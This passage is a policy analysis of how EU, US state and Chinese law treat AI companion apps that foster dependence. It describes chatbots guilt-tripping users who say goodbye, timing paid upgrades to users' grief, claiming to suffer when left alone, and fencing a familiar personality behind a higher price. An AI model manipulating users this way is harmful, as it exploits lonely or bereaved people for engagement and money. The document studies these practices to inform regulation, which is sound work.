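The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk, and Article 5 bans the practices that lawmakers considered unacceptable. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the original bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The first, Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions, and an authority must establish all of them:

1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
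2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques are meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

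The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets each condition. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and authorities must assess each case on its facts.

Releasing a companion app meets the first condition. The second uses the word "purposefully", but in the Commission's view nobody has to intend the manipulation. A model can learn it from training data or from human feedback that happens to reward it. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the clingy goodbyes in their audit came from developers' instructions or from training, but the difference may not matter under Article 5. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions. Unlike American deception law, the ban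 can also protect people who notice the manipulation but can't resist it.

The third condition covers any decision, so an authority would not have to argue that staying in a chat is a transactional decision. But the effect on behaviour must be substantial, and less than half a minute of extra conversation probably isn't. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group that the system affects, but they may consider the specific individual if the manipulation is highly personalised. That would be appropriate for a user whose app has stored what they said about a death.

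Two of the Commission's examples resemble practice (b), offering a paid upgrade when the user is distressed. In one, a chatbot shows advertisements that exploit users' emotional dependency to push them into seriously harmful financial decisions. In the other, software secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission classes the second as manipulation, not lawful persuasion. Article 5 prohibits neither practice without significant harm, and one overpriced voice call would not meet that threshold.

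### Why loneliness is not on the list

The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". An authority does not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because these people are presumed to be less able to protect themselves. It must still show that the system materially distorted behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

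The Commission reads the third ground as a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group. Extreme poverty qualifies, and so can temporary unemployment, heavy debt or migration status. But the Commission excludes "grievances or loneliness" because anyone can experience them. "Grievances" is an odd word here, and the drafters may have meant grief. Either way, the example app's user falls outside the ban unless age, disability or poverty makes them vulnerable.

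As a result, if an app sends the same message to a man who has lost his job and a man who has lost his wife, only the first may be protected. The Commission reasons that loneliness is not specific to any social or economic group. It also wants the bans interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is a fair reason to keep the list short, but it doesn't show that a bereaved person is harder to exploit than an unemployed one. The Commission partly fills the gap by noting that exploiting loneliness may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

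### When dependence counts as significant harm

Most companion app providers would probably base their defence on the harm condition. The Commission accepts that harm can be psychological, may accumulate over time, and may not be obvious at first. To decide whether harm is significant, an authority should consider its severity, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and how lasting or reversible it is. Short-term effects can also count if they occur often. That could help an authority act against messages that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, which do little individually but may reach the same person every night for a year.

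The Commission gives one example of a companion app it considers prohibited under Article 5 and one it considers lawful. The first imitates human emotions, makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour, and may cause significant harm such as suicidal behaviour. The second has a human-like design that makes it more engaging, but it does not manipulate people in ways likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency".

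These examples don't make clear whether dependence is itself a significant harm. The second suggests that it is, since dependency appears alongside serious psychological harm, but in the first, dependence looks more like a step towards something worse. Given the Commission's preference for narrow interpretation, an authority will probably need more than evidence that users would find it painful to leave. Records of people losing sleep, dropping friends or repeatedly failing to quit would make a stronger case than the published trials, in which average effects were small.

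A company might also blame a user's decline on the bereavement, not the app. The Commission excludes harm from outside causes that the company could not reasonably have foreseen, such as depression caused by events in a user's personal life that the company does not know about. The example app's maker could hardly use this defence, because the user told the app about the death.

### The duty to tell people they are talking to AI

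Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to someone like the "average consumer" in EU consumer law. It has applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, postponed other parts of the Act but left this duty unchanged. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities handle most enforcement.

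In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) considers that one prominent notice that the user is dealing with AI, given before the first interaction, is usually enough. For AI companions, however, periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" because users may form attachments or dependencies. The same applies to long conversations in which users may express distress, so general assistants may need reminders too. A line in the terms and conditions does not count as notice. A chatbot must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks. The exception for cases where this is obvious is narrow, and a company can't rely on it if its users include vulnerable people who might be confused.

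The European Commission approved the content of these guidelines in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated July 20, but said they would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language. The duty in the Act does not depend on the guidelines.

Some apps have blurred the line between people and software. The AI Accountability Lab found that Linky did not distinguish messages sent by human users from those sent by its AI characters, and that Paradot gave its characters jobs and home cities, like profiles on a dating app. Linky's is clearly the kind of practice Article 50 targets. Replika's "diary", which describes what a character did while the user was away, is a harder case. Article 50 requires a company to disclose that the character is software, but it does not require the company to be truthful about the character's feelings, and a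 user who knows it is software can still be moved by reading about its day.

### New York and California

New York passed the first American law specific to chatbots as part of its 2025 budget, according to JCOTS. The law has been in force since November 5, 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), and protects users of all ages. It defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A companion app would normally qualify, but a general assistant that remembers its users and never asks how they feel might not.

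The operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. It must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors. It applies to systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. This definition is broad enough to include some general assistants. But legislators exempted certain video games and smart speakers at the industry's request, and JCOTS reports that many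 advocacy groups then withdrew their support.

SB 243 gives adults two main protections. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and must take measures against sexually explicit material.

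California has the stronger remedy for individuals. Someone injured by a breach can sue for an injunction and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. New Yorkers have to rely on their attorney general. Neither state's law prohibits an operator from making an adult feel guilty for leaving.

### The state laws of 2026

JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which governors had signed 16 by the end of July. Congress has not enacted a chatbot law, though the House has passed one bill, the KIDS Act. Many of the state bills follow SB 243, and their provisions fall into four main types:

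- **Disclosure:** regular notices that the chatbot is not human, and bans on chatbots posing as licensed professionals.
- **Crisis response:** procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and directing users to help.
- **Reporting:** publication of safety measures and harmful incidents, usually once a year.
- **Protection of minors:** limits on sexual content, unpredictable rewards and manipulative design.

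Ten of the 16 laws have specific provisions for minors. According to JCOTS, several states focused on minors because a White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. State attorneys general usually enforce these laws, and JCOTS warns that they are often short of resources and have no technical agency to clarify vague terms such as "reasonable efforts".

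Washington's HB 2225 goes furthest in restricting the designs described earlier. Its definition of a companion chatbot is close to California's. The bill text from the Washington State Legislature requires operators to take measures to prevent manipulative techniques with minors. These include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, cut back or delete an account. They also include excessive praise meant to create attachment, statements that discourage breaks, attempts to isolate the user from family or friends, and requests for purchases presented as necessary to maintain the relationship.

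This is almost a list of the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in their audit, and it avoids most of the difficulties in consumer law. An authority would only have to compare the app's messages with the list and check what the company had done to prevent them. It would not have to prove a transactional decision, a substantial injury or the user's state of mind. But the protection covers only minors, although messages that make users feel guilty for leaving can harm adults too.

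Oregon's SB 1546 requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Oregon's law and Washington's companion chatbot law both require disclosures and suicide prevention protocols, and both allow individuals to sue. Washington's law also requires hourly reminders for minors. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

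Washington's broad definition may also surprise companies that don't think of their products as companions. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that a business using a chatbot to build brand loyalty could easily fall within the definition. The law exempts tools such as customer service bots, but MultiState considers the boundary unclear for systems that remember users and personalise their replies. That uncertainty burdens ordinary businesses, but it also makes it harder for a company to escape the law by calling its general assistant a productivity tool.

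### China's rules on human-like AI

China's regulators addressed dependence more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China consulted on draft rules from December 27, 2025 to January 25, 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). The draft covered AI services that simulate human personality and interact with users emotionally, and several provisions protected adults as well as children.

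The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or induce dependence. It required them to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. After two hours of continuous use, providers had to show a pop-up suggesting a break. Emotional companionship services had to offer an easy way to leave and could not obstruct users who wanted to go. The draft also prohibited "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions.

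Five agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, on April 10, 2026, and it came into force on July 15. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion* lists the State Administration for Market Regulation as one of the five. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names users' emotional dependence as one of the growing risks that prompted the Measures. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, reports that the Measures limit how models may behave and make providers liable for breaches.

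Providers also may not generate content for minors that encourages unsafe behaviour, provokes extreme emotional responses or promotes harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). Article 10 sets a design requirement for users in general, which Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* classes under consumer protection and transparency. Only the adopted wording binds companies, but the December draft still helps explain how the regulators think about dependence.

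Other governments could copy parts of this approach but would probably not want all of it. The draft also barred content that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activities, so the same rules that protect lonely users help the state control what chatbots may discuss. Requiring companies to assess every user's emotions would also give them a reason to monitor intimate conversations more closely.

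### The laws compared

The table covers the main provisions in force or adopted by December 2026.

| Law | Status | Who is protected | What it bans or requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Everyone | Bans manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | National authorities, with the EU's AI Office in some cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | In force | People vulnerable through age, disability or a social or economic situation | Bans exploitation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | As above |
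| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | In force | Everyone | Requires notice that the user is dealing with AI | As above |
| New York's companion law | In force | All users | Requires notices and a suicide protocol | Attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | In force | All users, with more for minors | Requires notices and a suicide protocol; limits sexual content for minors | People injured by a breach |
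| Washington's HB 2225 | From January 1, 2027 | All users, with more for minors | Requires notices and a suicide protocol; restricts manipulative techniques with minors | Attorney general and individuals |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | From January 1, 2027 | All users, with more for minors | Requires notices and a suicide protocol; restricts simulated romance and dependence with minors | Individuals |
| China's Interim Measures | In force | All users, with more for minors | Limit model behaviour; restrict harmful content for minors | Government agencies |

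### Do reminders reduce dependence?

Lawmakers who require reminders seem to assume that people will keep more distance if they remember that they are talking to a machine. None of the trials described earlier tested this, but some results cast doubt on it. Many participants in the British trial chose to say a longer goodbye to what they knew was an AI model, and several of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees were attached to companions they knew were artificial, so a reminder would tell them nothing new.

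Reminders could still help people who are confused. The warm models in the British trial slightly strengthened the belief that AI is conscious, and a well-worded notice might counteract it. A notice that only tells users they are talking to AI probably wouldn't counteract that belief, since someone can accept that a character is AI and still believe it has feelings. A notice saying "This character does not miss you when you are away" would address the belief more directly, but it would also be crueller.

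New York's three-hour interval between notices is a more practical problem. Even at two hours a day, the higher of the two figures for Character.AI, a typical user would see the notice at the start of a conversation but not the second one. Someone who can't sleep without a 40-minute conversation every night would also see only the first. More frequent reminders would reach more people, but the Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which users stop noticing messages they see too often.

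Reminders to take a break may work better than reminders about what the chatbot is, because they give people something to do. Auer and Griffiths's study of gambling pop-ups suggests that any effect would be small, though gamblers and companion users want different things. To learn more, companies could measure how often users in Washington take breaks or succeed in cutting back, before and after the state's law takes effect in January 2027, and compare the change with that in states without reminders. A randomised trial would give stronger evidence, and a company could run one in a few months.

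### The example app under these laws

The example app's user would get a notice that the character is AI and, if they became suicidal, a referral to a crisis service. The referral could matter a great deal to a grieving person. But neither protection would require the company to drop any of its four practices. Whether it must do so depends mainly on Article 5 in the EU and on the user's age in the United States.

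Washington's legislators described practice (a), the guilt-laden goodbye, more exactly than the other practices. From January, the state's law would cover it for a 16-year-old user but not for a 45-year-old. In the EU, it looks like a purposefully manipulative technique, but an authority would need to show that months of such messages had distorted the user's behaviour and were likely to cause significant harm. The Chinese draft would have been simpler to apply if the character had obstructed the user's exit, though a company could argue that a sad remark is not obstruction.

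Practice (b), offering a paid upgrade to a user in distress, closely matches the Commission's examples of manipulation, but for a $70 subscriber the harm requirement would usually not be met. It could be met for someone whom the app had led to spend thousands of dollars, since financial harm also counts. Grief and loneliness do not bring a user under Article 5(1)(b), because they are not among the vulnerabilities it lists. Washington's ban on soliciting purchases would not clearly apply even to a minor, unless the character said the upgrade was needed to keep the relationship going.

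Disclosure alone would not prevent practice (c), in which the character claims to suffer when left alone. The company could meet its duty to disclose by displaying "You are talking to an AI" above a message in which the character says it spent the day in pain. The claim could be a deceptive technique under Article 5(1)(a), because it gives users false information that influences them, but the ban again requires significant harm. Washington's law would cover the claim if the character made it to a minor who was trying to leave or cut back.

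These laws mostly do not cover practice (d), moving a familiar personality behind a higher price. A price change is not in itself a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, even if the company knows it will hurt users. If the character begged a user to pay so that they could stay together, Washington's law would protect a minor from that appeal. An adult there would have to rely on contract law and ordinary consumer law.

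## Where are new rules needed, and what has been proposed?

Existing law leaves five gaps for adults who come to depend on a companion app. It treats lost money as harm more readily than lost time or wellbeing, and it is poorly suited to vulnerability that develops while someone is using a product. Companies hold most of the evidence. Users have little protection when a company withdraws or reprices a companion, and outside licensed sectors such as finance and gambling, companies generally don't have to look for harm. Two European Commission proposals from autumn 2026 would narrow the first two gaps for adults but do much less about the other three.

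### The two European proposals

The Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, 2026 as COM(2026) 1100, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every EU country instead of through 27 national laws. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps the substance of the Directive, including the general clause, the bans on misleading and aggressive practices, and the blacklist. It adds a chapter on digital fairness with nearly twenty new obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Under Article 5(4)(c), any breach of that chapter would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not also have to apply the general clause.

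The Commission could investigate the most widespread infringements itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under Article 35(6). When national authorities work together on a cross-border case, the maximum fine would still have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. The Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The European Parliament and the national governments have not yet taken positions, so the text could change substantially.

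On September 17, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would protect minors online and includes an article on AI companions. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

### Harm in time and wellbeing

A user who spends two hours a night with an app on a flat subscription may lose sleep and friends, but no money beyond the fee. The FTC would struggle to show that this is a substantial injury. In the EU, the user's decision to keep chatting may not count as a transactional decision.

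Article 3(3) of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would make clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision under EU law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as one of several provisions that write an existing interpretation of the Directive into law. The change would remove the company's best defence of practice (a), trying to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye. An authority would still have to show that the effect was large enough to matter, and the experiments on goodbyes leave that in doubt for pleas to stay.

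The Commission also counts lost time as a harm to consumers. Its impact assessment estimates that the Act would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time, and impose recurring costs on business of €678 million a year. The detriment estimate depends on how the Commission values an hour of a consumer's time. The American cases on manipulative design, by contrast, were about unwanted charges. The explanatory memorandum also mentions risks to mental and physical wellbeing, but it creates no obligations.

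Article 17 deals with addictive design. Two days before the proposal was published, news outlets that had seen a draft reported that users would be able to switch off AI functions that simulate a relationship to keep them interacting, according to *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The published proposal is broadly consistent with this. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) says Article 17 recognises that "certain AI interactions" can encourage compulsive or excessive use, as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks can, and largely requires companies to provide an off switch.

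An off switch for simulated friendship suits a general assistant better than a companion app, because ChatGPT is still useful without that feature, whereas Replika would have little left to offer. The switch also helps only if users choose to use it, and people who depend on a character are probably the least likely to turn off its simulated affection. In online gambling, prompts to set voluntary deposit limits did not measurably help users.

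The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. It rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital rights network EDRi. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. These respondents chose to take part and already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what Europeans in general want.

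Turning features off by default would make sense for unprompted messages, relationship scores and replies that discourage users from leaving, since an app can comfort people without any of them, but not for simulated affection on an app that people install for affection. EU recommendations already favour this approach for children. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* lists disabling streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default among the existing measures, along with safeguards around chatbots built into online platforms.

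Article 29 bans conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter. The ban might cover a character that begs the user not to touch the switch.

Domínguez de Olazábal wants lawmakers to clarify that an off switch is no defence to manipulation, because a feature that users can turn off may still breach Article 10. A company might otherwise argue that anyone who leaves the feature on has accepted it. Article 10 prohibits traders from designing or running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. It would cover every trader with an online interface. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but that rule covers only online platforms and does not apply where consumer law does.

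How much Article 10 adds for dependent users may depend on the word "otherwise". If manipulation is unlawful whatever its economic effect, an authority could challenge practice (a) and practice (c), the claim to suffer when left alone, without evidence about spending or renewals. But "otherwise" suggests that the drafters saw manipulation as one way of distorting economic behaviour, and if so, some of the old difficulties remain. A company would probably also argue that an interface consists of screens and buttons, not what a character says, but this argument is weak for a chatbot because users operate the product by talking to it.

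### Vulnerability that arises during use

Neither the Directive nor the AI Act clearly counts loneliness as a vulnerability. A companion app can itself make users vulnerable, but both laws mostly treat vulnerability as something people have before they use a product.

Article 5(3) of the Digital Fairness Act would keep age and credulity on the Directive's list of vulnerabilities, replace infirmity with disability, and add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". That phrase comes from the rules on aggressive practices, where it is one factor in deciding whether a trader used undue influence. In Article 5(3), it would help decide whose point of view an authority takes when judging a practice.

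Recent bereavement fits these words well, so the example app's user would be better protected than under the Directive. A user who is only lonely might not be. Sibony and colleagues welcome the change as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal is much more critical, stressing that exhaustion, emotional distress or loneliness may change how people respond to commercial pressure. Such states often fall well short of impairing judgement. The British Act avoids this problem by simply listing "circumstances", so it would be a better model.

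It is also unclear whether attachment to the product is a "circumstance". A company would argue that the word means something that happened to the consumer elsewhere. The text does not require that reading, but a court could adopt it, particularly because the word appears next to "misfortune". A simple improvement would be to add a sentence to the preamble saying that dependence on the trader's own product can qualify. CERRE, which wanted the average consumer to remain the benchmark, might accept this more readily than a new article.

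Two further articles limit what companies may do with profiles of their customers, but neither quite reaches practice (b), offering a paid upgrade when the user is distressed:

- Article 12 bans targeting advertisements through profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if it uses specially protected data, such as data about health or sex life. A diagnosis of depression is health data. The fact that someone's husband has died is not.
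- Article 13 bans personalised pricing based on profiling if it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The example app charges everyone the same price for an upgrade and personalises only the moment it asks.

Neither article requires traders to process more personal data to find out who is vulnerable. That is sensible for privacy, but it gives traders a reason not to look closely at the data they already hold.

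The impact assessment's preferred option went further by including a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this ban does not appear in Article 12. Of everything in the package, the missing ban came closest to addressing practice (b). Lawmakers could restore it in a narrow form by prohibiting offers that a system triggers or times using signs of distress in a conversation. A company could comply by not giving its sales software access to the chat, and it would not have to diagnose anyone. An authority would still have to prove what triggered the offer.

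The KIDS Act addresses vulnerability that the product creates. Under Article 14, providers of AI companions and general chatbots accessible to minors must avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sees this as a shift from regulating what a chatbot says to regulating what the interaction becomes. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. Months of such messages might be harmful even if no single message looks harmful.

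Under the same article, these systems could not by default reuse what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Without that exception, a chatbot could lack the vital context that a child had expressed suicidal thoughts the night before. Chatbots built into social networks, video platforms or games could not be turned on automatically or displayed prominently, and children would need an easy way to opt out.

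Roeingh mainly objects that providers would have to predict when attachment turns into dependency, although the boundary is unclear. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The article also doesn't expressly cover model training, although training may be what makes a chatbot so agreeable and empathic.

Copying the whole of Article 14 for adults would be a mistake. Memory is a large part of an AI companion's value, and an adult can reasonably want it. The dependency test would be even harder to apply to people who install an app in order to become attached. A list of banned tactics, like the one Washington State has adopted for minors, would be easier to extend to adults. It would allow warmth and memory but prohibit simulated distress when a user tries to leave. Companies could invent tactics that aren't on the list, so someone would have to keep it up to date.

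### Proof locked in private conversations

Outsiders can see what an app shows a new user, but they can't easily find out what it shows someone after a year, which messages the company tested, or what triggers an offer. An authority usually needs that evidence to show that a practice was likely to change decisions or cause injury.

Legislators can solve part of the problem by writing rules that require less proof. The Digital Fairness Act would add ten deceptive designs to the blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. According to reports of the draft, these include repeatedly asking users to reverse a decision, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and faking notifications that someone has contacted the user. A character that pleads through several screens when a user cancels would probably fall under the first, and perhaps the second. The ban on fake notifications is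 harder to apply to an alert such as "Anna is thinking of you", because the character did send a message, even though nobody was thinking of the user.

Under Article 10(3), the Commission could add designs to this part of the blacklist without new legislation, such as messages that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. The power will be controversial because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for legislators. Sibony and colleagues want the power to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The narrower version is enough for companion apps if the Commission uses it.

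Another remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) calls for a presumption that addictive design is unfair when it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling. An authority would have to show that an app sends clingy messages when users say goodbye, and the company would then have to show that these messages don't keep people there against their wishes. The company is better placed to test this because it can compare users who received the messages with users who didn't.

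Reversing the burden of proof would be unfair if it applied to every design, because a small developer can't run a trial on each sentence its model might write. Courts may also object to presuming guilt when the penalty is 6% of turnover. A reasonable compromise would use the presumption for orders to stop a practice and keep the ordinary burden for fines. The change might be smaller than it sounds, at least in the Netherlands, where the Rotterdam court in the Fortnite case already accepted a plausible effect as sufficient.

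EU product liability law is moving in the same direction. A 2024 directive, which covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026, lets courts order a company to disclose evidence once an injured person has presented a plausible case, and presume a defect if the company refuses. It covers medically recognised psychological damage, so it would help a user who developed a diagnosable illness but not one who is only distressed at the thought of leaving the product.

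Audit access would produce evidence before anyone was hurt. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a threshold that few companion apps could approach. A rule for companion apps could require companies to keep records of the messages they test and what triggers their offers, and to give inspectors test accounts with months of invented chat history. Inspectors could then tell a character about a bereavement, try to leave, and see how it responded, without reading any real person's chats. This would not show how real users react, so it would work best alongside a ban on particular tactics, under which sending the message would be a breach whatever its effect.

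### Withdrawal and repricing of a companion

When a company changes an AI companion's personality, shuts it down, or charges more for it, users may lose something that no competitor sells. EU contract law can let them end the contract, but most want to keep the companion. In the United States, users depend mainly on what the company promised.

The Digital Fairness Act does little about this. Reports of the draft describe a clear button for ending online subscriptions, active consent before a free trial becomes a paid plan, and a reminder before automatic renewal. All three help people who want to leave. Article 13 might apply if a company used attachment to set the price, for instance by charging more to users with high relationship scores. But practice (d) charges everyone the same higher price for access to a familiar personality, so it involves no personalised pricing.

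The most practical remedy is advance notice. A law could require companies to warn users three months before closing a companion or substantially changing its personality, keep the old version running in the meantime, and let users download their conversations. If the price rises, subscribers could keep the familiar personality at the old price until their paid term ends, or longer if the company advertised the companion as lasting.

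No trial has tested whether advance notice reduces distress. Participants in the British trial grew sadder as the end approached, so a warning may spread the pain out rather than remove it. But many of them chose a longer goodbye, an option Replika's users did not have in February 2023.

A notice rule would need exceptions. If a model has started encouraging self-harm, the company should change it that day, however attached people are to the old version. A company would be tempted to call every unpopular change a safety measure, so it should have to record the reason. Bankruptcy is a harder problem because a firm without money can't pay for three more months of computing. Lawmakers could make larger companies set money aside for an orderly closure, at some cost to subscribers. For small developers, the right to download a chat history may be the most a law can realistically guarantee.

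A notice rule would also leave companies free to raise prices. That seems right for ordinary increases, and the law on misleading practices can already deal with a company that planned an increase from the start and hid it.

### No duty to look for harm

British banks and gambling firms have to monitor how customers fare and act on what they find. Companion apps have no such general duty towards adults in the EU, the UK or the United States. A company that never measures whether users can stop using its app may therefore be in a safer legal position than one that does and finds a problem.

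The Digital Fairness Act would not change this much. Its new obligations mostly concern particular features, so a company could provide every setting the Act requires without checking whether its users were coping. Several groups wanted a broader duty. EDRi's position paper proposed a "structural fairness duty". The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, argued that rules aimed at individual decisions can't deal adequately with designs that wear people down over time. The Observatory's paper *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed replacing "professional diligence" in the general clause with "digital professional diligence", to address how traders exploit their advantage over consumers online.

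The Observatory's diagnosis fits companion apps better than most products, because dependence builds up over hundreds of conversations and can't be traced to a single decision. The remedy is less convincing. With a new phrase in the general clause, courts would know what to disapprove of, but authorities would still act after the event and have to find the evidence.

The KIDS Act comes closer to a working duty of care. It would require providers to assess a companion's risks before release and monitor them afterwards, but it would exempt micro and small enterprises from the monitoring. Hundreds of companion apps are on the market, many from small developers, so the exemption could cover many of them. Extending these two obligations to adults would be the most useful single amendment to the current proposals. It would create records that an authority could ask to see, without requiring a licence.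 Basing the exemption on the number of users rather than on staff or revenue would make more sense, because a company with a dozen employees can reach a million people.

American scholars have developed a different idea, the duty of loyalty. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that some online companies should owe their users duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers, because people depend on these companies and tell them things they would not tell others. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed in 2021 that companies should not design products or use data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018, would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services, but Congress did not pass it.

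A duty of loyalty is stricter than the British Consumer Duty, which doesn't require firms to put customers first. The loyalty duty suits practice (b) particularly well because nobody would need to measure the injury to show a breach. For example, a therapist who used a patient's grief to sell an expensive course would be disloyal even if the price was clear and the course was good.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a duty to act in users' best interests is hard to reconcile with a business that earns money by keeping people's attention, since the company also answers to its shareholders. They worried that courts would dilute the duty and that companies would gain respectability from it. The objection also applies to companion apps, especially those that sell advertising. "Best interests" is also difficult to define for a user who wants an attachment that other people think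 is bad for them.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these difficulties. It would bar the company from using what users confide to the character to sell them things, and from having the character pursue a commercial aim hidden from the user. This would cover practice (b) and much of the advertising inside conversations. It would not cover practice (d), or practice (a) on an app that earned nothing from the extra time, so it could supplement a duty to monitor harm but not replace one.

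### Reactions to the Digital Fairness Act

Consumer protection commissioner Michael McGrath summed up the aim as "more choice and control for consumers", simpler rules for business and stricter enforcement (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). Critics quoted in the same article accuse the Commission of choosing "to bow to the tech bros".

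EDRi mostly objects that users would have to do the work of switching features off. Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes the blacklist but fears that off switches will end up like cookie banners, which companies made difficult to use and people then blamed on Brussels. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, makes the same comparison about one of the Act's rules and notes that some restrictions protect only minors. The comparison holds only in part, because websites ask for consent repeatedly, whereas an app could ask about relationship features once and save the answer.

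Apple, Google and TikTok argued during the consultation that existing law already addresses these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. TikTok urged the EU to enforce and harmonise existing laws first and opposed blanket bans on features, according to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*. The company also asked for centralised enforcement, which the package would partly provide.

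The companies have a point about deceptive buttons and false countdowns. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but says it has spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments. The companies' argument is much weaker for companion apps, because it is unclear whether the Directive covers an adult who stays in a conversation out of guilt or pays because of grief. Settling that through enforcement would take years of litigation.

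The ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, calls "addictive design" a made-up category. It points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and says that the Commission could not cite clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover any engaging book or television series.

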